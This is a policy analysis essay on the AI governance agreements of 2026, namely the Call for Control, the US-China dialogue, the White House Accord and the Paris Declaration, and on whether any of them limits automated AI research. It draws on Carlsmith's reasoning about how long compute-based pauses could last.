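Norway and Finland led the earliest appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". It does not name the thresholds. A threshold for automated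 AI research would fit, but testing before deployment might miss a model that a company only used internally.

Four days later the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The American text calls it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Chinese text says "AI" in the same places, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

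The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies that signed it promised four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and mentions that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, but Trump told reporters that companies should police themselves.

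Signatories of the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security (Government.nl, 2026) will work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings, and give whistleblowers confidential channels. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down their models, "including during training and internal use". But the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak, Stanciuc reports.

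| Document | Who signed or agreed | Provision closest to automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, 21 September | 20 countries and the European Commission | Meetings of states when AI crosses capability thresholds |
| US–China dialogue and channel, 25 September | The United States and China | Warnings about AI incidents |
| White House Accord, 29 September | President Trump, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Monitoring of capabilities during training |
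| Paris declaration, 9 November | Nine governments and nine companies | Shutdown mechanisms that cover internal use |

The Call for Control and the Paris declaration never mention AI that does AI research. Mascellino's account of the accord doesn't mention it either, and neither does the wording on AI that the American and Chinese governments published after their summit. The Paris clause on internal use comes closest, since automated research is an internal use of AI. But the clause only requires a company to be able to stop its models, so a company could comply while automating all its research.

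These documents provide little evidence that a narrow restriction is easier to agree on than a broad one, because governments have accepted neither. They have accepted testing and incident reporting, which give them more information about AI without directly slowing anyone down. Both would help a later restriction of either kind, particularly if governments treated a sharp acceleration in research as something to report. The Paris declaration leaves room for this by mentioning "precursor signals of serious harm" as well as incidents.

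### Where the companies stand

Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the accord and the Paris declaration. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed only the accord, and no Chinese company signed either. The Paris signatories said it was worth exploring whether an international "cooperation mechanism" for sharing information about incidents would help, which commits Anthropic and OpenAI to very little. Such a body would pass on warnings but could not license training or forbid research.

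Both companies have put more detail into proposals for American law. In June OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). Amodei's waiting period would also begin as a US law. When Amodei signed the White House accord, he told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The accord could therefore satisfy both someone who wanted a law and someone who wanted to avoid one. That probably made it easier to sign, but it also means we can infer little from it about what either would accept next.

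A company's voluntary restrictions are better evidence of what it would accept. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a narrow restriction, and its six-week training delay is closer to a broad one. Both are small, and neither depends on a rival doing the same. Rival companies' support for Amodei's September call is weaker evidence, because he was calling for a general slowdown. The July employees' letter is the public statement from inside the industry that is most clearly about automated research, and its only request is for the tools to pace that research.

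### Washington and Beijing

The two governments whose consent matters most have signed neither of the multilateral documents, the Call for Control and the Paris declaration. Twenty-four countries support at least one of them, and five signed both, but an agreement among those 24 would not cover most frontier developers.

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A limit on automated research would directly affect that aim, since automation is the most likely way for a lead of six to twelve months to become much larger. That gives China a reason to want such a limit, if it could be sure that American companies were obeying it. But automated research might also be China's best hope of catching up despite having fewer chips.

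President Xi Jinping has taken a more cautious tone than Trump and said that AI must develop under human control. That principle is consistent with the Beijing scientists' red line on self-improvement, but neither limits the speed of research.

The September summit between the US and Chinese presidents ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026). In November, before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue would also cover methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). A few days before the meeting,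 EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

The talks could still become useful because each government will learn how the other tests its models, and any restriction based on capabilities would need tests that both accept. Carlsmith warns that if each side assumes the other will certainly cheat, that assumption can cause the race they expect. Regular contact might weaken the assumption, though only evidence of compliance would justify much trust.

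### How long an agreement could last

Governments would probably accept a restriction lasting a few years more easily than one lasting decades, and Carlsmith doubts that a decades-long restriction would work. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute could match a leader that had paused in a little over two years. A project with a hundredth of the compute would need about four and a half years. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous systems for a few years by controlling compute, and perhaps longer.

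Automated research would shorten the time a secret project needs to catch up. If it halved the compute required every four months instead of every eight, a project with a tenth of the compute would catch up in about 13 months. A government that wanted a compute cap to last would therefore have reason to restrict automated research too, as the MIRI draft does, although the secret project would be the least likely to obey the restriction.

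Carlsmith thinks the limits should continue at each new level of capability, rather than end with a single decision that AI is safe. Developers would have to meet a safety standard before moving to the next level. Companies should find this easier to accept than an indefinite halt because it gives them a way to keep advancing. But it again raises the question of who approves each step, which is much easier to settle within one country than between rivals. For that reason Carlsmith is more hopeful about national laws than about international restraint, although a national law can slow a country's own companies only as long as its government tolerates competition from abroad.

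Carlsmith thinks the biggest obstacle is a lack of political will, and that this could change quickly as AI starts to affect more people's lives. Events since July give some support for this. There have been several official commitments, and the heads of rival companies have endorsed a slowdown, but neither the American nor the Chinese government has yet accepted a limit on development.
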